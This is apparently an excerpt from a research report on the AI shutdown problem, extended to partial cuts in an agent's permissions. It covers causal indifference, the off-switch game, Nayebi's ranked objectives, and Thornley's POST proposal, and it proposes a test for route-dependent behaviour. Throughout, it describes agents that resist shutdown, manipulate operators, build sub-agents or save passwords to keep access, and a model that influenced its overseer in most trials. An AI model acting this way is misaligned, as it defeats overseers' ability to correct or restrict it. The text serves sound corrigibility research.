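E[R_N | do(continue)] + E[R_S | do(stop)]

R_N is the normal reward, R_S is the reward after a shutdown instruction, and "do" marks an instruction that the calculation imposes from outside.

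In Carey and Everitt's theorem, R_S is −*k* if the agent fails to shut down and 0 if it does, which gives the agent a reason to stay able to shut down. If *k* is 100, building a sub-agent with a 1% chance of ignoring the instruction lowers the builder's expected reward by 1 unit, so it's worth 0.1 units of work to build an obedient one instead. Causal indifference therefore corrects the agent's neglect of its shutdown mechanism.

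It doesn't yet stop the agent from neglecting the work. With that R_S, the long job scores 10 + 0 and the short job 6 + 0, so the agent starts the long job and again delivers nothing. The designer has to count finished work in the stop term too, so that the long job scores 10 + 0 and the short job 6 + 6, and the agent chooses the short one. The agent gains nothing by trying to delay the cut, because the imagined instruction arrives at the end of step three regardless. It could still plan to ignore the instruction and finish the long job, which would score 10 + 10 − *k*, so *k* must be above 8 for the short job to score higher.

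Adding the two terms with equal weight amounts to assuming a one-half chance of a cut. If the real chance is one in ten, the agent still chooses the short job and delivers 6, although the long job would deliver 9 on average. The designer can change the weights, but must not let the agent's conduct affect them. If the agent could lower the weight on "stop" by persuading the operator to wait, it would have a motive to do so. The weights could come from a forecast of what the operator would do if the agent did not try to affect the decision.

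Carey and Everitt consider only one binary instruction. They expect solving this case to be key to solving the general one, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. But after a partial cut, the agent keeps working, so one that has lost code execution may still resist losing web access. Carey and Everitt also suggest treating each moment of a longer interaction as a separate shutdown problem, with all previous decisions as the agent's first move. This covers repeated opportunities to stop the agent, but not instructions that stop only part of its work.

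Fixing a probability for every possible *schedule* of cuts would extend the method to partial cuts. Each permission can disappear at the end of any step or never. With ten permissions and five steps, that makes 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 schedules, so the agent would have to work with a sample. It would choose the plan that delivers the most work on average over these schedules, minus a penalty for disobedience. The penalty should apply to each permission that the agent keeps after its withdrawal, because a penalty for each disobeyed cut would make refusing two separate cuts worse than refusing one cut that removes the same permissions. Carey and Everitt's theorem doesn't cover this extension.

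### Obedience, vigilance and caution

An agent with no motive to influence an instruction can still influence it by accident or for some other reason. Carey and Everitt give an example in which an agent gains a small reward for manipulating its operator, regardless of how this affects the instruction. The manipulated operator sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they would want. Agents with utility indifference and agents with causal indifference both manipulate the operator, leaving the operator with an expected utility of −1/4, which is worse than if the agent had shut down.

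Carey and Everitt therefore define good behaviour by its results. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

- *Obedience*: it shuts down whenever someone tells it to, even in situations that its own policy would never bring about.
- *Vigilance*: it leaves people able to notice when they should stop it, so they ask for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them.
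- *Caution*: shutting it down would do no harm on average.

Such an agent provably leaves people at least as well off, in expectation, as a neutral outcome would. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because even a vigilant person would then have good reason to leave it running.

Caution also requires the agent to prepare for cuts. Suppose that a half-finished long job leaves a database unusable, which makes people 3 units worse off. An agent that expects a cut at step three would violate caution by starting that job. A compensated agent would start it anyway, because its compensation would rise from 10 to 13.

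Obedience matters even if the agent is good at guessing what people want. In another example, a chatbot manipulates a user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it still shuts down whenever the user would benefit. But if the user's only wish is for the chatbot to obey, this policy scores −1, while shutting down scores 0. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a stronger guarantee that the agent does at least as well as shutting down would, even if people's wishes and behaviour change, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant. This guarantee is useful when operators cut permissions in several stages, because they often change their minds.

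These conditions are hard to build into an agent. Carey and Everitt propose maximising the task reward subject to all three conditions, and prove that this works if some policy satisfies them. But vigilance and caution both refer to what is actually good for people. A designer who could specify that exactly could tell the agent to maximise it directly, and would have much less need for shutdown instructions.

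Like causal indifference, these definitions concern a single shutdown. To cover partial cuts, caution would have to hold after each possible cut, so that the agent could lose any permission at any step, and then the next one, without causing harm.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

The conflict between preparation and resistance depends on the agent knowing what its work is worth. *The Veto Variable* discusses an exception, the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. An agent that is unsure of its objective can benefit from an off switch, because a person's decision to use it is evidence that continuing would be bad.

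Suppose the long job is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and does harm worth −20 with probability 0.3. Without an off switch, its expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If an operator stops the job exactly when it would do harm, the expected value is 7, so the agent would give up as much as 6 units to keep the switch. But if the operator stops the job half the time at random, the expected value is only 0.5, and the agent would rather have no switch.

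This motive therefore depends on the agent's opinion of its operator. Carey and Everitt give an example of the damage a wrong opinion can do. A person is equally likely to want any of three things. The agent can gain a little by manipulating them, but this may distort what they ask for. An agent with the right model of the distortion can correct for it and score slightly more than 2/3, while one with the wrong model scores about −2/3. An agent that follows instructions without manipulating the person scores 2/3 under either model.

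Soares and colleagues also doubt that uncertainty is enough. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and may want to find out. It would still resist attempts to stop it from drugging people, because it is certain that it should maximise satisfaction, which is the part of the goal the programmers got wrong.

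The off-switch game includes only one decision about shutdown. Its reasoning could extend to partial restrictions, since losing web access may be evidence that the agent's web work was doing harm. But many restrictions have other causes, such as a budget or a general security policy. Those restrictions are not evidence about the value of the agent's work, so the agent has no reason to welcome them.

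### Ranking obedience above the task

Another option is to let the agent foresee cuts accurately and make obedience count for more than the work it would lose. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* sets out five objectives, in descending order of weight:

1. Deference, which scores +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
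2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Truthfulness, which scores +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, which penalises actions that change how well a range of other goals could be met.
5. The task itself, with a utility between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum. If the weights are α₁ to α₅, in descending order, they must also satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

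α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅

where |c_min| is the size of the smallest impact that the fourth objective can register. With B = 1 and |c_min| = 1, weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are sufficient. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy is then always to wait for approval, tell the truth and choose the option with the least impact. Only after that does the agent consider the task.

This arrangement could solve the problem of the two jobs. The task objective can use a truthful forecast and choose the short job, while the higher objectives rule out disabling the switch to finish the long one. But the agent can still influence the operator through what it says. Among truthful messages with equally low impact, it chooses the one with the best expected result for its task, given how the operator is likely to respond. If a carefully selected set of true facts would get it two more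 steps, it has a reason to present them.

A February 2026 revision of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* tries to limit such influence by penalising actions that, compared with doing nothing, change how easily the environment could shut the agent down in the next step. The measure takes the highest probability of shutdown over everything the environment might do, so it would detect a jammed switch but not an operator whom the agent had persuaded not to use it.

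### Where the guarantee stops

Real agents learn their objectives imperfectly, and Nayebi's single-round result allows for this. Let ε be the agent's planning error plus four times the error in its learned utility. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is at most Cε, where C depends on the weights. For the weights above, C is 5/3, so if ε is 0.03, the probability of failure is at most 5%.

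The guarantee for several rounds is much more demanding, because each safety margin must exceed 2B_max γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B_max is the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The paper concludes that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 in the best case, and suggests limiting the size of rewards if γ is higher. However, the conditions as written require γ to be below 1/9. The margin for low impact is always less than α₄, and B_max is always more than 4α₄, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1. For the weights above, γ must be below 1/43.

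An agent with such a low discount factor hardly plans. If it receives the reward when it finishes a job, it prefers the long job to the short one only if 10γ⁵ exceeds 6γ², so γ must be above about 0.84. At γ = 1/9, it values the long job at less than a four-hundredth of the short one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any agent that would choose the long job if there were no cut, unless the designer limits the rewards.

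The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a more patient agent might still behave well. But suppose that rounds after a shutdown score nothing for deference, and that acting once without approval would disable the switch for good. The agent would lose less than 5α₁ across all its objectives by acting. At γ = 0.9, waiting for approval in every later round of a long task is worth about 9α₁ in deference alone. The agent would therefore disobey once to prevent a shutdown and keep scoring for deference in later rounds.

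Other parts of the theorem are also weak in practice. Nayebi represents the gradual loss of human control by a number between 0 and 1, and proves that the probability that this number exceeds λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T), provided the agent commits none of the failures above. For λ = 0.5 and only five rounds, this bound is 97.5%. The bound on benefit to people requires the task's expected utility to be at least B in every safe situation. If this utility is for a single round, as the definition implies, it can't exceed B either, and the formula then allows no error.

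The theorem also addresses Soares and colleagues' concern about successors by assuming that every sub-agent inherits the five objectives, but an attacker might overwrite those objectives. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever misbehave. One could build an agent that misbehaves only if a given program halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. A check is feasible over a limited number of steps. The 2025 paper called the framework implementable, whereas the 2026 version calls it a formal solution for the off-switch game and cautions that it isn't ready for direct use in current language models.

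Nayebi's model has many rounds but covers only one shutdown. If the operator refuses an action, the agent shuts down permanently, so the operator can't, for example, withdraw web access and let the rest of the work continue. The measure of human control doesn't represent such partial restrictions either, because it tracks what people can still do to the agent, not what the agent may do. An extension would need a deference score for each permission and a rule that scores withdrawing several permissions together the same as withdrawing them separately.

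Soares and colleagues object more generally to outweighing a bad incentive. They argue that a designer whose toaster would burn the bread shouldn't add a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. An agent penalised for deception still has a reason to look for forms of influence that the penalty doesn't cover. The same objection can be made to Nayebi's agent, because its task objective still favours a later cut and only its other four objectives outweigh that preference. An agent with incomplete preferences, which doesn't rank a short run against a long one, might have no such preference to outweigh.

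## Specifying agents that do not rank every restricted state

Penalties and compensation are meant to counteract an agent's preference for keeping its permissions. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which assumptions produce such a preference, and proves three theorems about agents that can influence a shutdown button. The theorems cover a wider class of agents than the earlier proofs by Soares and colleagues, because they don't assume that the agents maximise expected utility.

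### Three theorems about a button

In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. The theorem has six conditions:

- *Option set independence*: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Backward induction*: it predicts what it would choose at the next step, and evaluates its present actions accordingly.
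- *Indifference to attempted manipulation*: it doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button.
- *Indifference to shifts between equals*: moving probability between outcomes that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- *Transitivity*: the same condition as in classical utility theory.
- *Better chances*: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

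Such an agent will reliably try to prevent a button press if it prefers what follows when nobody presses the button, and to cause one if it prefers what follows a press. The proof doesn't depend on a press ending the run, so it also works for a partial cut in permissions.

The second theorem concerns how often an agent will have such a preference. It keeps option set independence and transitivity and adds *completeness*, the classical condition that the agent can compare any two options. An agent that meets this condition and has no preference between two options must be indifferent between them. If this agent has no preference between X and Y, it prefers any improvement on X to Y. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The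 agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of them, so in at least 30 it has a reason to want the button pressed or left alone.

The third theorem, which concerns patience, assumes option set independence, completeness and transitivity, and that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when the button is pressed. Under these assumptions, an agent that gives up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give something up to influence the button. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent between stopping after 50 facts and continuing for one more step without finding any. It will forgo the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Agents have to be patient to be useful, but more patient agents will give up more to influence the button.

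To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, a designer has to make it violate at least one condition. Compensation violates option set independence. Training the agent to dislike tampering violates the third condition of the first theorem, but there are so many ways to tamper that Thornley doubts anyone could confirm the dislike was general and strong enough. The remaining candidate is completeness.

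### The sweetening test

Suppose an agent can finish either with web access and 6 units of work done or with code execution and 5 units, and it shows no preference. A tester can find out why by *sweetening* one option slightly, for instance by raising the 5 units to 5.1. If the agent was indifferent, it now always chooses code execution. If it still has no preference, it doesn't rank the two options, and has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap* between them. A single improvement that fails to settle the choice proves a gap, but to prove indifference, every improvement and every worsening of either option has to settle it.

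Indifference requires an exact balance, so a fixed payoff for shutdown is nearly always too high or too low. A gap in the agent's preferences doesn't require that precision, because the agent still has no preference when the payoff is slightly off.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. The agent has many preferences between runs that end in shutdown after the same length of time, but none between runs of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses randomly between them.

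This seems to imply that the agent would resist shutdown at random. Thornley replies that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. It might have a 99% chance of a long run if it resists and a 1% chance if it allows shutdown, but a long run and a short run are possible either way. The agent is therefore choosing between two gambles over the same lengths, and POST allows it to prefer one.

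A further condition determines what that preference is. Suppose a wheel decides which flavour of ice cream you get, and you have no preference among the flavours. You then wouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between different lengths won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley calls this *neutrality*, and illustrates it with an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

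| Action | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped late | Chance of stopping late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip in both cases, and allows it.

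The argument holds only if resisting has some disadvantage for the agent, which Thornley thinks is almost always true. One exception is accidental resistance, as when the agent builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because the site is convenient. In another, the agent takes surviving after it resists as evidence of its own power, and so expects to make more paperclips in a long run. Resisting may then be worse in a short run but better in a long one, and neutrality doesn't determine whether the agent resists.

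Neutrality also leaves open most choices about investment, which are worse if the run is short and better if it is long. With some further conditions, Thornley derives *Neutrality+*, under which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l)

Here X_l is what the agent expects from X if the run has length *l*, u_l is its utility function for runs of that length, and the sum covers every possible length. The sum doesn't include the probabilities of the lengths. A designer can give some lengths more weight by rescaling their utility functions, but the agent can't change those weights.

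Such an agent can prepare for a cut without resisting it. In the earlier choice between a long job worth 10 and a short job worth 6, the long job scores 0 if the cut comes and 10 if it doesn't, while the short job scores 6 in both cases. With equal weights on the two cases, the totals are 10 and 12, so the agent does the short job. It doesn't use up 1 unit of work to make the cut less likely, because that would lower the score in both cases. Causal indifference gives the same result once its stop term counts finished work.

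### From run length to permission sets

Thornley's theorems concern shutdown. To extend the proposal to partial cuts in permissions, a designer has to replace "same length" with a condition on permissions, and two obvious replacements have very different effects.

The first is to let the agent compare only runs with the *same sequence of permission sets*, meaning the same permissions at every step. The argument for neutrality still applies, so the agent won't give anything up to change which cuts happen or when. Even a penalty of 1 unit per cut does no harm, because the total is the same for all runs with a given sequence and cancels when they are compared.

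But this doesn't make the agent path-independent, because it has a separate utility function for each sequence and nothing requires those functions to agree. After losing web access and then code execution, it might prefer to continue working, while after losing them in the reverse order it might prefer to write a handover note and stop. The two routes are also incomparable to the agent, rather than equally good, by the sweetening test: if one of them let it finish an extra 0.1 units of work, it still wouldn't prefer that route.

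The second replacement is to let the agent compare all runs with the *same final permission set*. The agent can then compare every route from both permissions to neither, but it might still prefer losing both at once to losing them separately. The designer therefore has to add that runs with the same final set are equally good if the agent gets the same work done. This gives full path independence, and the agent would then choose whichever route offered an extra 0.1 units.

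The drawback is that the agent will try to delay cuts. Losing both permissions at step ten leaves the same final set of permissions as losing them at step one, but lets the agent do more work first, so it prefers the later cut. If every run eventually ends with the agent shut down, the final set is always empty. The agent can then compare all runs, and Thornley's theorems apply again.

To avoid both problems, a designer can keep the first replacement but require that, for any given permission set, the agent use the same utility function, on the same scale, to evaluate the remaining work, regardless of the route by which it reached that set.

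| The agent compares runs with | How it compares the three routes | Gives up work to delay a cut? | Same later choices on every route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same permissions at every step | not at all | no | not necessarily |
| the same final permissions, equal if the same work gets done | as equal | yes | yes |
| the same permissions at every step, with shared utility functions | not at all | no | yes, with the same forecast |

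The last version meets only some of the requirements that could count as path independence. The route doesn't affect how the agent ranks its options or how it acts. But requiring all routes to have equal totals is meaningless for this agent, because it never compares the totals.

Only authorised cuts should count as changes in the sequence. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a specific signal. Being hit by a car would disable a neutral robot without changing the length of its run in this sense, so the robot will still wait for traffic to pass before it crosses a road. Likewise, if an intruder's removal of web access doesn't count as a cut, the agent still has a reason to prevent it.

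Neutrality is a problem where permissions depend on good behaviour. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2. Stealing will almost certainly get it shut down before it can earn another $100. The neutral agent steals, because $2 is better than $1 if the run is short and $102 is better than $101 if it is long. The threat of losing permissions would not deter such an agent. Thornley replies that the operator can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law, since it won't resist.

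### How unranked options can be exploited

A well-known weakness of incomplete preferences is that an agent can trade its way to an outcome it considers worse than the one it started with. Let A+ be finishing with web access and 6 units of work done, A finishing with web access and 5 units, and B finishing with code execution and 5 units. An agent that compares only runs with the same final permissions prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. If someone offers it B in exchange for A+, it may accept. If they then offer it A in exchange for B, it may accept again, which leaves it with its original permissions and 1 unit less work done. If it decides each time by tossing a fair coin, this happens one time in four.

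Foresight doesn't help, because although the agent can predict that B may lead to A, it doesn't rank A+ against a gamble between A and B either. An agent that compares only runs with the same sequence of permission sets wouldn't count the result as a loss, since the two exchanges give its run a different sequence.

One remedy is for the agent to keep its present option unless the one offered is better. It then refuses the first exchange, but if it starts with A and can reach A+ only through B, it also refuses the first step towards a certain gain. For cuts in permissions, this remedy is worse than the problem, because an agent that always keeps its present permissions when it does not rank them against the alternative prefers them by Thornley's behavioural definition, and so resists every cut it can.

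A better rule forbids the agent from choosing anything worse than an option it has already declined. The agent may decline A+ and accept B, but it must then refuse A. This rule makes the agent's conduct depend on its history even though its preferences don't. Suppose a second agent started with B and never had the chance to choose A+. Both agents now have the same permissions, completed work and preferences, but only the second may accept A.

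An agent can follow the rule only if the summary of its history includes the options it has declined. The specification must also limit the rule to the agent's own choices. Otherwise, an agent that once declined A+ would have a reason to resist if the operator later imposed A.

### Whether the past may count

The economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson hold that a rational choice depends only on what can still happen. On this view, two agents that have the same remaining options and want the same things should choose alike, whatever they declined earlier. Gustafsson uses this principle to argue that rational preferences must be complete, since an agent with incomplete preferences could be led from A+ to A.

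Others allow the past to count. The philosopher Edward McClennen defends *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out even if it would now choose differently. The economist Mark Machina gives the example of a mother with one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than pick a child herself. If the coin favours her son and she considers only the future, she again prefers a toss to giving him the treat, so she keeps tossing and never gives it to either child. It seems reasonable for her to let the first toss count.

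Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences need not be complete or even transitive, as long as they never form a cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and one is strictly better. The agent in the example passes this test because its only ranking is between A+ and A.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen proposes a choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences. The rule is meant to stop the agent from taking any sequence of actions that foreseeably leaves it worse off, while keeping it willing to shut down as time passes. A reader objects in a comment on the paper that the rule only moves the problem to the start. When someone switches the agent on, it chooses between a plan in which the shutdown button is pressed and one in which it isn't, and from then on it acts as though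 its preferences were complete. If that is right, an operator could get an agent committed to keeping its permissions, depending on how it made that first choice.

An agent facing exchanges like these can have at most two of three properties: gaps in its preferences, choices that depend only on what lies ahead, and protection against being led from A+ to A. A designer has to choose which to give up, but can do so without deciding which side is right about rationality. A designer who wants conduct that doesn't depend on the route has to keep the second property and give up either the gaps or the protection.

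Thornley argues that the problem shouldn't arise in practice. If every available action leaves every run length possible, Neutrality+ ranks all the agent's options, and the gaps in its ranking matter only in training. But neutral agents also violate the independence axiom of classical utility theory, which exposes them to other sequences of trades that lose money. Thornley expects that changing their preferences in response would be difficult for such agents and would use up resources.

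The violation of independence also makes resolute choice dangerous. In one of Thornley's examples, a coin toss will decide whether an agent could earn a further $3 by running for longer. Before the toss, the agent wants to arrange to resist shutdown if the extra $3 becomes available. This plan raises its expected total in a long run from $2.50 to about $3.33 and leaves its total in a short run at $2. After the toss, the agent no longer wants to pay for resistance, so it can carry out the plan only by binding itself in advance, for instance by building a robot that resists on its behalf. If the robot costs $1, it isn't worth building.

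A resolute agent does not need a robot, because it does what it planned. Suppose resisting would cost it $0.50, which it pays only after the profitable result. The plan to resist scores about 3.11 + 1.50 = 4.61, compared with 2.50 + 2 = 4.50 for the plan to allow shutdown, so the agent plans to resist and then resists. The rule against choosing something worse than a declined option is safer than full resoluteness, because it only forbids certain choices and does not commit the agent to a plan.

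### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward that trains agents to satisfy POST. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays the end of the run. It plays the same grid many times in a row without remembering its earlier runs. In run *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

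λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier runs of the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. With λ = 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice earns 0.9 times the usual reward if it does so again, and 1.11 times if it chooses the short one. Since it can't remember what it chose before, it does best by choosing each length half the time.

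Thornley and colleagues use two measures. *Usefulness* is the fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths. With two lengths, it ranges from 0 if the agent always chooses the same one to 1 if it chooses each equally often. They prove that the best policy for this reward maximizes both measures, and simple agents learned to be useful and neutral.

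In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the method on neural networks in grids not used in training, and on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which answered multiple-choice questions about such grids. They trained the networks with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. The default agents received the plain value of each coin as their reward.

| Agent | Usefulness, default | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, default | Neutrality, new reward |
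|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The networks trained with the new reward were less useful than the default agents on the training grids but more useful on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice helped prevent overfitting. If the split were the same in every grid, a neutrality of 0.75 would mean that the agent chose one length about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split.

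Cullen and colleagues also gave the language model 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Doing so promised a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, while leaving the overseer alone promised more reward for any given run length. The default model chose to influence the overseer in 91% of cases, and the model trained with the new reward did so in 47%. This is an improvement, but a neutral agent would never influence the overseer. A rate of 47% is what one would expect from a model that has learned to choose between short and long runs with equal probability, but has not learned to avoid giving up reward to influence run length. They leave a direct test of Neutrality+ to future work.

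Training for permissions would be harder. A grid with one button has two possible lengths, but an agent with ten permissions can lose them by more than 102 million routes, even ignoring timing. Cullen and colleagues grouped their runs in series of 32. A series that size can include at most 32 routes, so the method would rely on the agent generalising from a tiny sample.

### Whether the cost is worth paying

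Thorstad questions both the theorems and the remedy. The first theorem assumes that the agent doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button, but an agent that respects people's wishes will care if someone has asked it to shut down. Thornley accepts that an aversion to tampering would help but doubts that anyone could verify that an agent has it. Thorstad answers that the agent needs specific training against tampering only if it is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop, which the theorems don't show. The disagreement is about how well respect for requests generalises, which a theorem can't settle. POST is meant as a backstop in case that respect generalises badly.

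Thorstad's second criticism is that POST makes agents less useful. A neutral agent reasons like someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they end up in jail, they will have more money if they haven't paid. That reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley considers a similar case and replies that the reasoning is sound for an agent that has no preference between a short run and a long one. But the agent's user may well have one. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long run 100, an agent that chooses each half the time is perfectly useful by the formal measure but collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long run can make the loss as large as one likes.

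Neutrality+ avoids the coin toss when every length remains possible, but it doesn't prevent the underlying loss. Suppose an agent has lost web access by mistake and could regain it by sending the operator a short message. The message would use up 0.1 units of work, and regaining access would let the agent do 4 more. If restorations count as part of the sequence of permission sets, a neutral agent won't send the message, because it won't give up any work to change its permissions in either direction. The operator would have to notice the mistake unprompted, or reward the agent separately for reporting such losses.

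## Testing a real system for route dependence

A deployed language-model agent has no written utility function to inspect, so a tester has to judge from its behaviour whether it meets the specification. No published experiment appears to have brought an agent to the same set of permissions by different routes and compared the results. One reason may be that few agent systems can withdraw permissions gradually. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found mechanisms for granting and checking an agent's permissions, but almost none for revoking them while the agent is working.

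Existing experiments cover parts of the problem. Some give models the same information in different orders, and others stop an agent or take away a tool. A test of route dependence can use elements of both.

### Building routes that differ only in the cuts

Suppose the agent ends up with neither web access nor code execution. The tester sends it two notices at fixed points in its work, then a new job that needs neither permission. Only the notices differ between routes.

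| Route | First notice | Second notice |
|---|---|---|
| Web access first | removes web access | removes code execution |
| Code execution first | removes code execution | removes web access |
| Both at once, early | removes both | neutral |
| Both at once, late | neutral | removes both |
| Never had either | neutral | neutral |

A neutral notice might announce a new format for log files and be about as long as a notice that removes a permission. All runs then have the same number of messages, similar context lengths and the same last instruction. The joint cut appears twice, once early and once late, because models may give extra weight to the most recent messages. If the early and late versions differ from each other as much as they differ from the stepwise routes, timing could explain the whole effect. The last route measures how well the agent does the new job when nothing has been removed.

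The work completed before the new job must also be the same. The agent can spend the time between notices on tasks that need neither permission, or the tester can replay a recorded history, as Biyani and colleagues did for their stop requests. Replay gives close control, but the agent can't react to one cut before the next arrives, so a tester needs live runs too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) has a useful design for live runs, which compares agents that lose their authority silently with agents that receive a notice, using pairs of runs with identical responses up to the change.

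Every notice should give the same reason, or none, because the stated reason affects compliance. The tester should also run the experiment twice, once with the schedule of cuts announced at the start and once without. An agent that knows the schedule learns nothing about future cuts from the route, but one that doesn't may reasonably expect a second cut after the first.

The tester then compares three things across routes:

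- *Task performance*: how much of the new job the agent completes, and how well.
- *Compliance*: whether the agent accepts each cut, asks for a delay, refuses, or carries on without comment. These need separate counts. Explicit delays and refusals made up only 17% of the non-compliant responses that Biyani and colleagues recorded on software repairs, and 29% on command-line tasks. Most of the others simply issued more task commands.
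- *Attempts to keep access*: whether the agent asks for an exemption, saves passwords or data before a cut, or builds a sub-agent that keeps the tool.

A test can reveal attempts to keep access only if the agent has an opportunity to make them. The test by Biyani and colleagues begins when the stop request arrives, so an agent that had talked its operator out of sending one would score as fully compliant. A tester could let the agent email the operator or edit the file that lists its permissions, either of which would take the agent a little work.

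Some runs should have no cut, as a control. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) includes such runs in a test that otherwise tells an agent to halt after its first or second command. Without them, a tester can't distinguish an agent that stopped because of the order from one that would have stopped anyway.

### How many runs the test needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true refusal rates on two routes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

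n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

runs on each route. Telling 5% from 10% therefore takes 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 runs per route. If the tester compares three routes with one another and corrects for making three comparisons, the number rises to about 575. Current models often refuse less than this, and telling 0.8% from 1.6% takes about 2,900 runs per route. That is expensive but feasible, since Biyani and colleagues planned 3,000 responses per model on each of their three datasets.

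An agent can refuse in more runs when a restriction is split, even if it responds to each cut in the same way. Suppose it refuses any cut with probability 5%, whatever came before. It refuses in 5% of runs with a joint cut, but in 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of runs with two cuts, because it has two opportunities to refuse. A test with 430 runs can detect a difference of about this size, so the tester could wrongly conclude that the agent's attitude depends on the route. The tester should therefore report refusals per cut as well as per run. The per-run figure still matters because an operator who splits a restriction in two will face more refusals from this agent.

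Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that the routes are equal. The tester has to decide how large a difference is acceptable and then show that the true difference is smaller. If the true refusal rate is 5% on both routes and the limit is 2 percentage points, this takes about 2,000 runs per route. Even an agent that never refuses in 430 runs could have a true refusal rate of 0.7%.

These figures hold only if the runs are independent, but runs on the same task tend to give similar results. Four hundred runs on ten tasks therefore provide much less information than one run on each of four hundred tasks. The best plan is to use many tasks, put each through every route, and compare the routes within each task.

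### How splitting and reordering information affects models

The experiments closest to a comparison of joint and separate cuts deal with ordinary instructions. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received the complete instruction at once.

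The new wording explains little of the drop, because the models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message. When the pieces arrived over several turns, the models lost little of their ability, and their best runs became only 16% worse. But the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that the models proposed complete answers too early, filled the gaps with guesses, and still relied on those guesses after the missing details had arrived. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns.

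Newer models still have the problem. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026, the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a drop whether or not models could look up documents, and the retrieval method that did best with complete questions lost the most when the questions came in pieces.

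*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) cites studies that reduced the drop by changing how models are trained or by resetting their context. *Found in Conversation* (2026) tests a self-teaching method on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and measures how much of the lost performance they recover. The code for the original experiment is available in Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026), so a tester can adapt the experiment to notices about permissions.

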